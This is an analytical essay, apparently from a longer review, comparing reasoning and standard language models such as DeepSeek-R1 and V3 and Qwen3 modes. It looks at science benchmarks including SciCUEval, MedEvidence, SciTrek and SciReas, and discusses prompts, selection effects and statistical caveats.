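The prompt probably widened the gap between V3 and R1. The examples printed in SciCUEval include the instruction "give your answer directly without any other characters." V3 therefore had to name the winning material in its first few tokens, without writing down the four values. R1 received the same instruction but wrote its trace before the answer, so it could list the values first. V3's scores are for what Ariel and colleagues, in their study of baselines, call requested direct answers. A prompt that let V3 write a few lines of working might have closed much of the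 gap, but SciCUEval has no such condition. Its result is therefore better evidence that *some* written working helps with these questions than that R1's long traces are necessary.

Two other results complicate this explanation. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B still scored only 19.2% on the integration questions about materials, although it found single rows 83% of the time. Writing a trace was not enough for a small model. Some standard models did much worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.1% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.9%, which suggests that they often replied with something other than one of the four identifiers, such as the density itself. If V3 sometimes did the same, part of its deficit comes from answering in the wrong form.

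### Tables against graphs and texts

R1 led V3 by 17.5 points on tables, 12.8 on texts and 6.9 on knowledge graphs. Tables account for 41% of the questions but nearly 60% of the gap. The next table shows all ten sets, along with scores from a second experiment in which the team asked the questions without supplying any material.

| Set | Material | V3 | R1 | V3, nothing supplied | R1, nothing supplied |
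|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatTab | Table of inorganic compounds | 56.62 | 73.71 | 14.82 | 6.34 |
| IaeaTab | Table of nuclear data | 54.07 | 71.89 | 22.65 | 16.01 |
| MolTab | Table of molecules | 59.85 | 74.69 | 31.88 | 12.61 |
| ProtTab | Table of proteins | 52.08 | 72.44 | 26.20 | 10.26 |
| GoKG | Graph of gene functions | 72.29 | 79.18 | 39.75 | 31.40 |
| HipKG | Graph of protein interactions | 63.42 | 69.66 | 14.76 | 10.69 |
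| PhaKG | Graph of genes, drugs and diseases | 52.18 | 58.66 | 15.80 | 11.51 |
| PriKG | Graph of diseases and related biology | 51.92 | 58.20 | 17.33 | 10.29 |
| MatText | Materials science papers | 45.31 | 63.09 | 51.18 | 45.30 |
| BioText | Laboratory protocols in the life sciences | 66.74 | 74.79 | 60.07 | 56.43 |

R1 led V3 by between 6.2 and 6.9 points on each of the four knowledge graphs. To answer an integration question on a graph, a model has to collect links, such as every protein that interacts with a given one, but usually doesn't have to compare numbers. R1 led by 3 to 16 points on these questions, compared with 31 to 44 on tables. On the graph of gene functions, V3 already got 88.7% of the integration questions right, and the two models tied on inference at 95.6%.

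R1 also made mistakes on graphs. When asked what interacts with both epilepsy and diabetes mellitus, it answered that no entity in the data did. The correct answer was the drug gabapentin. The team presents this as a sign that even a strong reasoning model has trouble combining links.

The text results are harder to interpret. On the materials papers, R1 answered 92.6% of the integration questions correctly and V3 only 42.3%. But Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller standard model, scored 89.6%, and Qwen3-8B scored 97.3%. V3 also scored lower overall on questions about these papers when it was given the papers than when it was not. Its low score probably had a cause other than a lack of reasoning, perhaps the way it formatted its answers. If V3 had matched R1 on those 222 integration questions, the overall gap between the two would have been about one point smaller.

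The papers may also have distracted V3. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), which varies the documents a model receives, likewise found that some models did better with no documents than with the relevant ones mixed with distractors.

On the laboratory protocols, V3 scored slightly higher than R1 on integration, 95.0% against 90.9%. R1's lead on the protocols came from inference, where it scored 65.4% and V3 scored 35.0%. The team illustrates this with a question about why an immune therapy works better on lung tumours growing in a mouse's lung than on tumours under its skin. R1 chose the right option and V3 chose a wrong one. The team concludes from this example that reasoning models have a significant advantage in understanding texts.

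GPT-4o-mini's results count against that conclusion. This small standard model scored 65.0% on the materials papers and 79.2% on the protocols, ahead of R1 on both. GPT-4o also beat R1 on both. GPT-4o-mini's lead over R1 on the materials papers is small enough to be chance, but its 4.5-point lead on the protocols probably is not. On inference questions alone, GPT-4o-mini led R1 by about 7 points in each set.

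One possible explanation for the high score on the text sets is that GPT-4o helped to check the answers. Inference questions on texts ask which conclusions follow from a study's results, which can be debatable, and related models may share opinions about debatable cases. The marking is also strict. Some questions have several correct options, and GPT-4o received no credit when it chose only A where the key had A and B. The printed results do not show how much either factor mattered. A model can score highly on the text sets without a reasoning mode, but on tables R1 was 17 points ahead of GPT-4o and 30 ahead of GPT-4o-mini.

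### Scores with nothing supplied

The experiment without supplied material gives little support to the idea that R1 leads because it better recalls public materials databases, protein records and papers. In that experiment, V3 scored higher than R1 on all ten sets, averaging 29% correct to R1's 21%. With the material, R1 averaged 70% and V3 57%, gains of about 49 and 28 points.

If recall were the source of R1's lead with the tables, R1 should also have been ahead without them, but it was far behind. These figures don't prove that R1 has the worse memory, because scores also depend on whether a model guesses. A model that declines to guess the number of sites in material mp-768851 gets no credit, while one that guesses among four named materials is right a quarter of the time.

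The supplied material clearly matters for tables and graphs. R1 went from 6% to 74% on the table of inorganic compounds, and it must have read most of those answers from the table. On the protocols, by contrast, V3 got 60% right and GPT-4o-mini 56% without any documents. The text questions are multiple choice, and general knowledge or elimination can be enough to answer them, so a high score is weak evidence that a model used the documents. Llama 4 Maverick, a large standard model from Meta, gained about 1 point from having the protocols and lost about half a point from having the materials papers. Context therefore did not help every model on the text sets, although the team writes that it "consistently enhances performance".

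### Does reasoning improve grounding?

SciCUEval interprets R1's first place in locating as a sign that explicit reasoning can "effectively enhance factual grounding". The scores don't provide enough evidence for this. R1 led V3 by 3.3 points on locating, and V3, which produces no reasoning trace, came second among the 18 models. More than a third of R1's extra correct locating answers came from the nuclear data alone, where it scored 91.8% and V3 scored 79.9%. On the protein table, the two scored almost the same.

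Even where R1's lead is large, the comparison can't show that the reasoning trace caused it. R1's different post-training may have made it better at reading tables even without a trace. The prompt also restricted V3 to direct answers more strictly than most users would.

The larger problem is that a model can answer correctly without relying on the supplied material, and the team never changed a value in the tables to see whether R1's answers changed accordingly more often than V3's. The experiment without supplied material removed everything at once, so it shows that a model needs the table but not that it used the right row.

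The absence questions come closest to such a test, because the team deleted the entry needed to answer them. R1 found that kind of entry 94% of the time when it was present, but declined to answer only 12% of the questions when it was missing. A wrong answer can still come from the supplied material, so failing to decline does not necessarily mean that a model ignored it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked about the publications linking two proteins, with the relevant entry removed, it listed publication numbers from another row, relying on the supplied data but misreading what the data covered.

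The prompts also discouraged models from declining to answer. The printed examples never mention declining, and those for the text sets asked for only the labels of the correct options, none of which is a refusal. On the unanswerable questions in the text sets, R1 never declined, and GPT-4o and V3 each declined no more than about 2% in either set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more than half of these questions despite the instructions. It also got only 20% and 13% of the text inference questions right, so it may have declined many answerable questions too.

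The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a single question. The team asked Qwen3-8B to list every material in a table whose crystal symmetry has the symbol Amm2, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. With reasoning on, the model listed exactly the three correct materials, whereas with it off, it listed them among many wrong ones. The team suggests that the written reasoning kept the model's search to the crystal symmetry column. This explanation is plausible, and both answers came from the same weights. But the team chose the example as an illustration, and one question is not enough to tell how often reasoning has this effect.

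## Model comparisons on full papers, clinical studies and literature search

SciCUEval gives models database entries and short texts. Researchers more often work with whole papers, which are longer, sometimes contradict one another and usually have to be found first. R1's largest lead over V3 on SciCUEval was on questions that require combining several entries. If long reasoning helps a model combine evidence in general, R1 should also lead when the evidence is a set of clinical trials.

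### Clinical questions from Cochrane reviews

A systematic review gathers the studies that bear on a medical question and assesses what they show together. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, publishes such reviews. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) turned the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews into a test of 284 questions called MedEvidence. One question is whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than medical therapy, worse, or equally well.

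The model receives the studies behind the conclusion but not the review itself. There are 329 studies in total, 114 of them as full articles and the rest as abstracts. The model must choose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

Reaching the reviewers' answer can take real calculation. One of the reviews pools two trials of a cholera vaccine. The risk ratio, which is the risk of cholera with the vaccine divided by the risk without it, was 0.24 in one trial and 0.55 in the other. The reviewers averaged the logarithms of these ratios and gave each trial the weight

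w = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

where SE is the trial's standard error and τ² estimates how much the true effect varies between trials. With standard errors of 0.11 and 0.15 and a τ² of 0.33, the trials count for 50.8% and 49.2%. The average logarithm is 0.508 × (−1.43) + 0.492 × (−0.60) = −1.02, which corresponds to a pooled risk ratio of 0.36.

Pooling can also reveal an effect that no single study shows. Three studies of resuscitation by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, but in the pooled results survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (95% interval 1% to 46%). In an example from the paper, a model answered "no difference" because all three studies had reported similar survival.

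### Reasoning and standard models on MedEvidence

Of the 25 models that Polzak and colleagues tested, V3 did best, with 62.40% of answers correct (95% interval 56.35 to 68.45). OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a standard model, followed with 60.40%. The paper shows R1's overall score only in a chart, but the score follows from R1's results on three groups of questions. The published percentages fit a total of 250 questions rather than 284: 130 with only abstracts as sources, 63 with only full articles and 57 with both. R1 answered 78, 33 and 36 of these correctly, which makes 147 of 250, or 58.8%. The same calculation gives the last column for the other models (all scores in per cent):

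| Model | Abstracts only | Full articles only | Both | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 63.8 | 46.0 | 77.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 60.0 | 52.4 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (standard) | 55.4 | 36.5 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's responses (reasoning) | 63.8 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (standard) | 60.8 | 41.3 | 43.9 | 52.0 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 63.1 | 46.0 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
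| Llama 3.1 70B (standard) | 60.0 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 54.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B (medical reasoning) | 60.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 32.8 |

V3 led R1 by nine questions, which is too few to establish that V3 is better. V3 was ahead by 5 questions on abstracts and 8 on mixed sources, and R1 was ahead by 4 on full articles, so only one of the two models was right on at least 17 questions. The McNemar test gives p = 0.049 if there were exactly 17 such questions, and p above 0.05 if there were more. But the result rules out a large advantage for R1. Even if the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for R1's gain runs from about −12 to +5 points, well below its 23-point lead on SciCUEval's integration questions.

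The reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 8.8 points higher than the standard version. Both versions gave a valid answer every time, so formatting can't explain the difference. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the standard version to 57.9% and the reasoning version to 59.1%, narrowing the gap to 1.2 points. Training on R1's responses may have taught the model something it can also learn from examples, such as when to use each of the five labels.

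The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-70B matched its base model, Llama 3.1 70B, when the sources were abstracts, but got almost nothing right with full articles. It could process only about 16,000 tokens at a time, so it received longer material in pieces and revised its answer after each one. It also often failed to give one of the five permitted answers.

MedEvidence prompted every model to think step by step and give a rationale before its answer, so V3 also reasoned in writing, usually for a few sentences. The test therefore compares long, trained reasoning with short, prompted reasoning, and doesn't measure how much either one adds over a direct answer. On SciCUEval, V3 had to answer immediately. The two sets of results are compatible if a few written steps provide most of the benefit of reasoning.

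Polzak and colleagues also removed the chain-of-thought instruction for five models. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points for V3 and by 0 to 1.6 points for the other four. This suggests that even short reasoning adds little here, but if the required format still included a rationale, the models were still reasoning. Polzak and colleagues report only one score for the hybrid model Qwen3-235B, so its two modes can't be compared.

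### Uncertain effects and weak evidence

Reasoning and standard models tended to fail on the same kinds of question. They did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", less well on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect". Every model did poorly on "uncertain effect", and the models often confused it with "no difference". The distinction matters to a doctor because "no difference" means the evidence supports similar outcomes, while "uncertain effect" means the evidence is too weak to tell.

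One question concerns schools that tested the contacts of people with COVID-19 every day instead of sending them home for ten days. The reviewers judged the effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. V3 answered "no difference", citing the interval and the lack of a significant difference. No model got this question right. Another question concerns a study of 87 premature infants, only two of whom developed a serious bowel disease. V3 was the only model to correctly answer "uncertain effect", citing the small sample and the few cases.

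Accuracy also depended heavily on whether the studies agreed with the review. V3 scored 92.45% when every study supported the reviewers' answer and 41.21% when none did. This contrast is partly circular, because the team counted a study as agreeing if V3, given only that study, gave the same answer as the review. For a question with only one study, agreement is therefore almost the same as V3 being right. Two clinicians repeated the task on 50 questions each and matched V3 on whether a study agreed 74% of the time, so the measure does reflect the studies, but with a lot of noise.

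A second measure, the reviewers' own grading of how certain their evidence was, avoids this circularity. Models matched the reviewers' conclusions more often when the reviewers had rated the certainty highly. Polzak and colleagues tried to correct the models' neglect of study quality with a prompt that made each model summarise a study's design and population, grade its evidence on a standard scale and only then answer. The five weakest models improved, but the accuracy of V3, the strongest model given the prompt, dropped by nearly 20%, and scores still depended on the certainty of the evidence.

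The questions are hard for people too. Three clinicians each answered 20 questions from the same material. They averaged 71.7% and took about ten minutes per question.

### Counting across whole articles

Like MedEvidence, *SciTrek* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025) uses long papers, but it doesn't require judgement about medical evidence. It joins full scientific articles from eight subjects into collections of about 64,000 to 1 million tokens and contains 2,121 questions about the articles' titles, authors and references. One example is "How many references do articles with exactly two authors have?" A model can answer this without understanding the science, but it has to find every author list, pick out the right articles and count their references.

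To generate the questions, the team built database tables for each collection, listing every article's title, number of authors, number of references and citation links. They wrote queries, ran them to get the correct answers, and had a language model rephrase the queries as questions. They could also ask each question with either the full articles or the tables, which averaged only about 2,000 tokens.

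The table below gives F1 scores for collections of about 64,000 tokens (four articles on average) and 128,000 tokens (almost six).

| Model | Articles, 64K | Articles, 128K | Tables, 64K | Tables, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 7.2 | 7.3 | 47.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 50.2 | 42.3 | 92.7 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard | 15.0 | 16.4 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 62.5 | 55.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
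| Llama 3.3 70B, standard | 25.3 | 15.1 | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's responses, reasoning | 29.0 | 9.0 | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1, standard | 36.0 | 29.7 | 82.8 | 73.3 |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 74.0 | 63.8 | 97.2 | 89.2 |

The Qwen3 models are separately trained standard and reasoning versions, not hybrids. The reasoning versions scored 35 to 48 points higher than the standard ones, and the small Qwen3-4B with reasoning beat GPT-4.1 in every column. Llama's reasoning version did better than its standard version with the tables, but scored 6 points lower with the longer set of articles.

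Even when given the facts in a short table, the standard Qwen3-30B scored only 53.8, so much of its difficulty lay in filtering, counting and sorting. Reasoning removed most of this difficulty, raising the score to 88.3. This was close to the 91.8 that the team got by having a model translate each question into a database query and then running the query.

Qwen3-30B still did worse with full articles than with tables, scoring 37 points lower without reasoning and 33 points lower with it. The similar drops suggest that reasoning barely helped the model extract facts from the articles, but the model kept 62% of its table score with reasoning and only 30% without it, which suggests a considerable benefit. The proportion is probably the better measure, because a model must first extract the facts correctly and then calculate correctly, and the chances of success multiply. Part of this benefit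 may again come from better counting, since the tables list the number of references, whereas a model given the full article has to count them.

The reasoning traces suggest that the remaining weakness is extracting facts from the articles. Li and colleagues examined 60 questions that every model had failed. Three of the reasoning models usually made a sound plan but invented some of the facts it required, most often the number of references in an article, and then reasoned correctly from the wrong number. Extraction errors also affected database queries. The score fell from 91.8 to 49.9 when a language model first had to fill the tables from the articles, even though the database itself makes no mistakes in counting or sorting.

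As on SciCUEval, the prompt told the standard models to answer without intermediate steps, so the gains are measured against direct answers. Some failures occurred because the standard Qwen3-4B often replied "NULL", which the prompt reserved for questions with no answer in the material, and GPT-4.1 often gave the answer in the wrong form.

Training a model to answer directly, without written reasoning, can narrow the gap. The standard Qwen3-4B gave exactly the right answer to 2.5% of questions on collections of up to 128,000 tokens. It reached 19.8% after training on direct answers and 32.9% after reinforcement learning with reasoning traces. But Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, did better after training on direct answers (11.6%) than after reinforcement learning (5.9%). The two training methods differ in more than whether they use reasoning traces, so neither result isolates the effect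 of the traces.

### Finding a missing citation

MedEvidence and SciTrek provide the model with papers. A model that has to search for them must also choose what to look for, evaluate the results and decide when to stop. A reasoning trace could help with each of these steps.

In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) built an agent to find missing citations. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses one action after another. They tested it on CiteME, a set of 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation removed. The agent can search titles and abstracts in Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers. It can also search the text of the papers and ask for the paragraphs around the excerpt before selecting a paper.

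Averaged over five runs, the agent found the original citation 68.1% of the time with R1 as its language model and 59.7% with Kimi-K2, a standard model from the Chinese company Moonshot. People scored 69.2%. In a paired analysis of a single run, R1 led Kimi-K2 by 19.2 points (95% interval 9.4 to 28.0). That is more than twice the five-run difference of 8.4 points, so chance seems to have inflated R1's lead in that run.

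Since the two models are unrelated, R1's lead may have causes other than reasoning. Kimi-K2 also writes down a thought before each action. In one printed example, R1 wrote out doubts about its first idea and considered alternatives, while Kimi-K2 wrote that it was confident and moved on. The models chose different papers, and human judges accepted both.

That example is typical. An excerpt often has several suitable citations, so Choi and colleagues asked people with a background in computer science to judge the alternatives that the agent suggested. R1 and Kimi-K2 tied at 71.6% for their first suggestion, and Kimi-K2 led by 87.8% to 82.6% with five suggestions. R1 was therefore no better at finding a suitable paper, although it more often found the one originally cited.

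The search tools made a larger difference than the choice between these two models. Kimi-K2 scored 36.2% with an earlier agent that lacked the text search and the request for context. Adding only the request for context raised the score to 53.1%, adding only the text search raised it to 57.7%, and adding both raised it to 59.7%.

### Reasoning before and after a search

Tests on biomedical questions show more clearly where in a search models reason. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) provides 16 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and about 60,000 short-answer questions, such as which gene is mutated in a childhood eye cancer. A single abstract is enough to answer each question. The table shows the percentage of questions that two standard Qwen2.5 models answered correctly, both on 5,000 of these questions and on BioASQ, a set of questions written by people.

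| Method | 3B, PaperSearchQA | 3B, BioASQ | 7B, PaperSearchQA | 7B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.7 | 15.8 | 27.5 | 24.9 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 20.3 | 16.5 | 29.7 | 23.4 |
| Retrieved abstracts supplied | 32.0 | 30.0 | 36.5 | 29.7 |
| Search during reasoning, by prompt | 30.8 | 29.4 | 36.5 | 31.5 |
| Search during reasoning, after training | 41.6 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 44.8 |

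Without documents, a chain-of-thought prompt added only 1.2 points on average. Supplying retrieved abstracts added about 10 points more. Prompting the model to alternate between reasoning and searching gave the same average as supplying the abstracts, 32.05%. Alternating raised the average further, by about 11 points, only when the model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

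In their traces, the trained models do plenty of reasoning before a search. They pick out the key terms in a question, combine them into a query, or state a tentative answer and then look for confirmation. They do very little reasoning after they receive the abstracts, and tend to answer immediately without discussing what the abstracts contain.

*PaperSearchQA* offers two possible explanations. Reading off a short fact may be easy enough to need no written steps, or training may have improved the model's reading through changes to its weights. Either way, the written reasoning in this system seems to help mainly with search. The experiment doesn't measure how much it helps, because no version of the trained model searches without it. The pattern may also be specific to questions that one abstract can answer, since a question that required comparing three trials would leave more to work out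 after the search.

### Searching for papers that inspire new work

In some searches, the right paper doesn't resemble the question. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced their projects or could have. The resulting test has 894 research questions, each worded as it stood before the project produced its main findings. For each question, a system has to find the helpful papers among 191,000 computer science papers. It is scored on recall, the share of the helpful papers that appear in its top 20 results.

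Most of the systems were embedding retrievers, which convert the question and every paper into lists of numbers and rank the papers by how close their numbers are to the question's. Two of the seven main embedding retrievers, ReasonEmbed and Inf-Retriever-v1-Pro, were specially trained for searches that require some inference to link the question to a document. They did not beat the strongest general-purpose retrievers, which found 39% of the helpful papers for a project's central question and 51% for questions about one subfield. This is only indirect evidence about reasoning modes, because an embedding retriever doesn't write out reasoning steps when it ranks papers.

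The search agents are a closer test. Kim and colleagues built them on GPT-4.1 and on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and let them search repeatedly, read results and refine their queries. Agentic search found 42% of the helpful papers, while the best retriever on its own found 48%. This is probably because the agents that used a retriever could only choose among the papers it returned. The retriever ranks by similarity, and the helpful papers were no more similar to the questions than related papers that the researchers had rejected, so refining the queries would do little to help.

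An agent built on a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, did only slightly better, finding 51% of the works. But its training data may have included the finished papers, whose reference lists name many of those works.

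## The same model with reasoning on and off

Testing one model with its reasoning mode on and off, or at low and high effort, avoids most of the training differences that complicate comparing R1 with V3. In these tests, reasoning usually raises scores on science questions. The gains are largest on questions that need calculation and often small when the answer is in a supplied text.

### Ten science tests at two levels of effort

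Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They combined ten existing tests into a suite called SciReas. They kept 75 of 111 groups of questions, dropping any group in which a sample of 20 included a question that needed no outside knowledge or only a single step. They took at most 200 questions from each group in the four most expensive tests, which left 15,567 questions. They also removed tasks that require reading figures or extracting data from tables and papers, so SciReas is mostly closed-book. The main exception is SciRIFF, whose questions come with scientific text.

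The team ran six commercial reasoning models at low and high effort. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, low effort meant a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens and high effort meant no limit. For o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5, the team used OpenAI's "low" and "high" settings. It also ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and on. The table gives the average gain of the six models in points and Qwen3-8B's scores in per cent.

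| Test | What it asks | Six models, gain from low to high effort | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | Competition mathematics and physics | +6.1 | 28.5 | 21.3 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level science and engineering | +5.9 | 23.3 | 38.3 |
| SciBench | College-level scientific problems | +4.9 | 54.1 | 68.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | +4.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
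| LabBench | Cloning, laboratory protocols and DNA sequences | +4.0 | 37.0 | 38.2 |
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate physics | +2.5 | 31.0 | 59.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Science, mathematics and health | +1.7 | 73.4 | 81.7 |
| SciKnowEval | Application of scientific knowledge | +0.9 | 38.0 | 41.8 |
| SciRIFF | Questions on supplied scientific text | +0.7 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| SciEval | Applied knowledge and calculation | −0.8 | 81.5 | 84.0 |
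| Average | | +3.1 | 47.0 | 53.6 |

The gain averaged 3.1 points but varied widely between models. The weakest model at low effort, o3-mini, gained 6.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 0.4, at almost 12 times the cost, and did slightly worse on five of the ten tests. Gemini may have lost so little at low effort partly because a model with a limited reasoning trace can still work through a problem in its visible answer.

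SciRIFF is the most similar to the contextual questions in SciCUEval and MedEvidence, and reasoning made almost no difference on it. All six models scored between 46% and 54% at both levels of effort, which left plenty of room to improve. They may have had less room than those scores suggest, because the SciRIFF score combines five different measures and a good answer can lose points on one of them.

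Qwen3-8B gained 6.7 points on average with its reasoning mode on, and nearly nine tenths of that gain came from UGPhysics, SuperGPQA and SciBench. Its score fell on OlympiadBench, which is odd because reasoning raised its MATH-500 score from 87.4% to 97.4% in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Lost or unreadable answers are a more likely cause of the fall than worse mathematics.

The gap between low and high effort leaves out whatever the first steps of reasoning contribute. The BAAI FlagEval Team (2025), in *FlagEval Findings Report*, measured that part too. The team, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, collected 41 recent questions from college courses, mostly with open answers, and dropped those that nearly every model could solve. The questions include some from the humanities and social sciences, so this is not purely a science test. The scores, in per cent, are averages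 over four runs:

| Model | Minimal effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.9 | 69.5 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.2 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 73.8 |

GPT-5 made more than 80% of its total gain between minimal and low effort, so the 3-point gain on SciReas probably understates its total gain from reasoning. The smaller model kept improving further up the effort scale. With 41 questions, each is worth 2.4 points, so the difference between GPT-5's medium and high settings is too small to be meaningful.

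Newer models score so high on these tests that there is little room to show a gain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered all 41 questions correctly in a single trial, although some of the questions had been online for months before the model's release. GPT-5 at high effort had already reached 82.4% on GPQA and 88.6% on the MMLU-Pro questions in SciReas. All the models that these two teams ran in more than one setting date from 2025.

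### How SciReas-Pro widens the gap

Many SciReas questions are easy once a model remembers the relevant fact. To find the ones that need long reasoning, Li, Liu and colleagues kept every question that at least one of o3-mini and o4-mini missed at low reasoning effort but solved at high effort. The resulting set, SciReas-Pro, has 1,260 questions, or 8% of the suite.

On these questions, GPT-5's gain from high reasoning effort grew from 3.01 to 12.22 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew from 0.35 to 2.30. Reasoning models' lead over standard ones, such as o3's over GPT-4.1, also widened.

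Some of the wider gap between the two modes comes from how SciReas-Pro selects questions. In the invented example of 200 questions from the discussion of paired comparisons, the model answered 24 questions correctly only with reasoning and 10 only without it, a gain of 7 percentage points. The SciReas-Pro rule would keep the 24 and discard the rest, including the 10, so the model would score 0% without reasoning and 100% with it.

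Luck makes this worse, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose o3-mini has an even chance of solving each of 1,000 questions at either effort level. By chance, it will miss about 250 of them at low effort and solve them at high effort, and all 250 will enter the selection. It will also solve about 250 others at low effort and miss them at high effort, but its answers won't add any of those to the selection. If the team ran o3-mini again on the first 250, the gap would disappear. The scores of o3-mini and o4-mini on SciReas-Pro therefore don't show how much they gain from reasoning.

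GPT-5 and Gemini were not used to select the questions, so chance variation in o3-mini's and o4-mini's answers during selection does not inflate their gaps. Their wider gaps show that different models need long reasoning for some of the same questions. But GPT-5 may share some weaknesses with o3-mini and o4-mini because the same company made all three, and Gemini's gap remained small.

Li, Liu and colleagues better addressed this objection when they repeated the procedure with Qwen3-32B, a model from another company. They kept the 3,208 questions that it solved with its reasoning mode on and missed with it off. The table shows the gaps in points.

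| Comparison | All of SciReas | Questions selected with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| o3, low to high effort | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, low to high effort | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open-weight model), low to high effort | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 12.5 | 33.3 |

None of these models is obviously related to Qwen3, yet all four gaps at least doubled. The selection therefore picks out a real property of the questions, and the effect is not confined to OpenAI's models. But the larger gaps apply only to the selected questions. A 12-point gap on 8% of the suite adds only about 1 point to GPT-5's overall gain, so a chemist with an ordinary question should expect a gain closer to 3 points than 12.

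The team offers two further checks, and both are weaker than they look. The first measures whether models agree on which questions need high effort. With o3-mini's list treated as correct, the lists from o4-mini, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had an accuracy of 72% to 94%, depending on the test. But accuracy normally also counts the questions that neither model lists, so two models that each listed a random 5% of the questions would agree on about 90% of them. Consistent with this, agreement was highest on SciEval, where extra effort barely changed the scores.

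For the second check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare wrong answers given at low effort with correct ones given at high effort. It attributed 91% of the failures to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge, and the researchers' own review of a sample of 80 gave 90%. But the prompt described the questions as "reasoning-intensive" and labelled the two answers as coming from a low-reasoning and a high-reasoning model, which may have biased the result. The distinction between the two causes is also not clear-cut, because long reasoning can itself help a model recall a fact, as the same team argues from separate experiments called KRUX.

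### Calculation and differences by discipline

Li, Liu and colleagues also sorted SciReas questions by whether they contain a number, ignoring digits inside words and formulas such as H₂O. This gave 8,527 questions with numbers and 4,757 without. Raising the reasoning effort helped more on the questions with numbers, as Sprague and colleagues had found for chain-of-thought prompts. This is a crude way to identify mathematical questions, since a biology question that only mentions a dose or a temperature counts as one.

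The same marker, the presence of numbers, applies to 1,172 of the 1,260 questions in SciReas-Pro (93%), compared with 64% of the questions the team sorted in the full suite. The wide gaps on SciReas-Pro are therefore mainly gaps in calculation, and its other 88 questions are too few to show how much long reasoning helps elsewhere in science.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning traces that R1 had written for mathematics problems, and another on traces for questions from science and engineering forums. The copy trained on mathematics improved from 14.3% to 17.6% on the SciReas-Pro questions with numbers. On the 88 without numbers, it improved from 11 right to 12, while the copy trained on science traces got 21 right. For these questions, the model seemed to need practice on the subject matter as well as in writing long reasoning.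 But a difference of nine questions is weak evidence, and the same training on Llama 3.1 8B produced a gain of only two.

Differences between disciplines seem to follow the same pattern. Qwen3-8B gained 28.8 points in undergraduate physics but only 1.2 in laboratory biology (LabBench). With high reasoning effort, however, GPT-5 gained 4.0 points in physics and 7.8 on LabBench, its largest gain on any of the ten tests. Some LabBench tasks involve working through DNA sequences and cloning steps, which contain few equations but require keeping track of many intermediate results. The kind of work a question requires is probably a better guide to the gain from reasoning than its discipline.

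### Qwen3 at eight sizes

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives percentage scores for both modes at all eight model sizes, so readers can see how the gain changes with size. The tests include GPQA Diamond, for which the Qwen team averaged scores over ten answers to each question, and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that covers general knowledge and is only partly about science.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, off | GPQA Diamond, on | Gain | MMLU-Redux, off | MMLU-Redux, on | Gain |
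|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.9 | 27.9 | 5.0 | 44.6 | 55.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 40.1 | 11.5 | 64.4 | 73.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7 | 55.9 | 14.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.3 | 62.0 | 22.7 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 64.0 | 9.2 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.8 | 65.8 | 11.0 | 84.1 | 89.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.6 | 68.4 | 13.8 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 5.2 |
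| Qwen3-235B | 62.9 | 71.1 | 8.2 | 89.2 | 92.7 | 3.5 |

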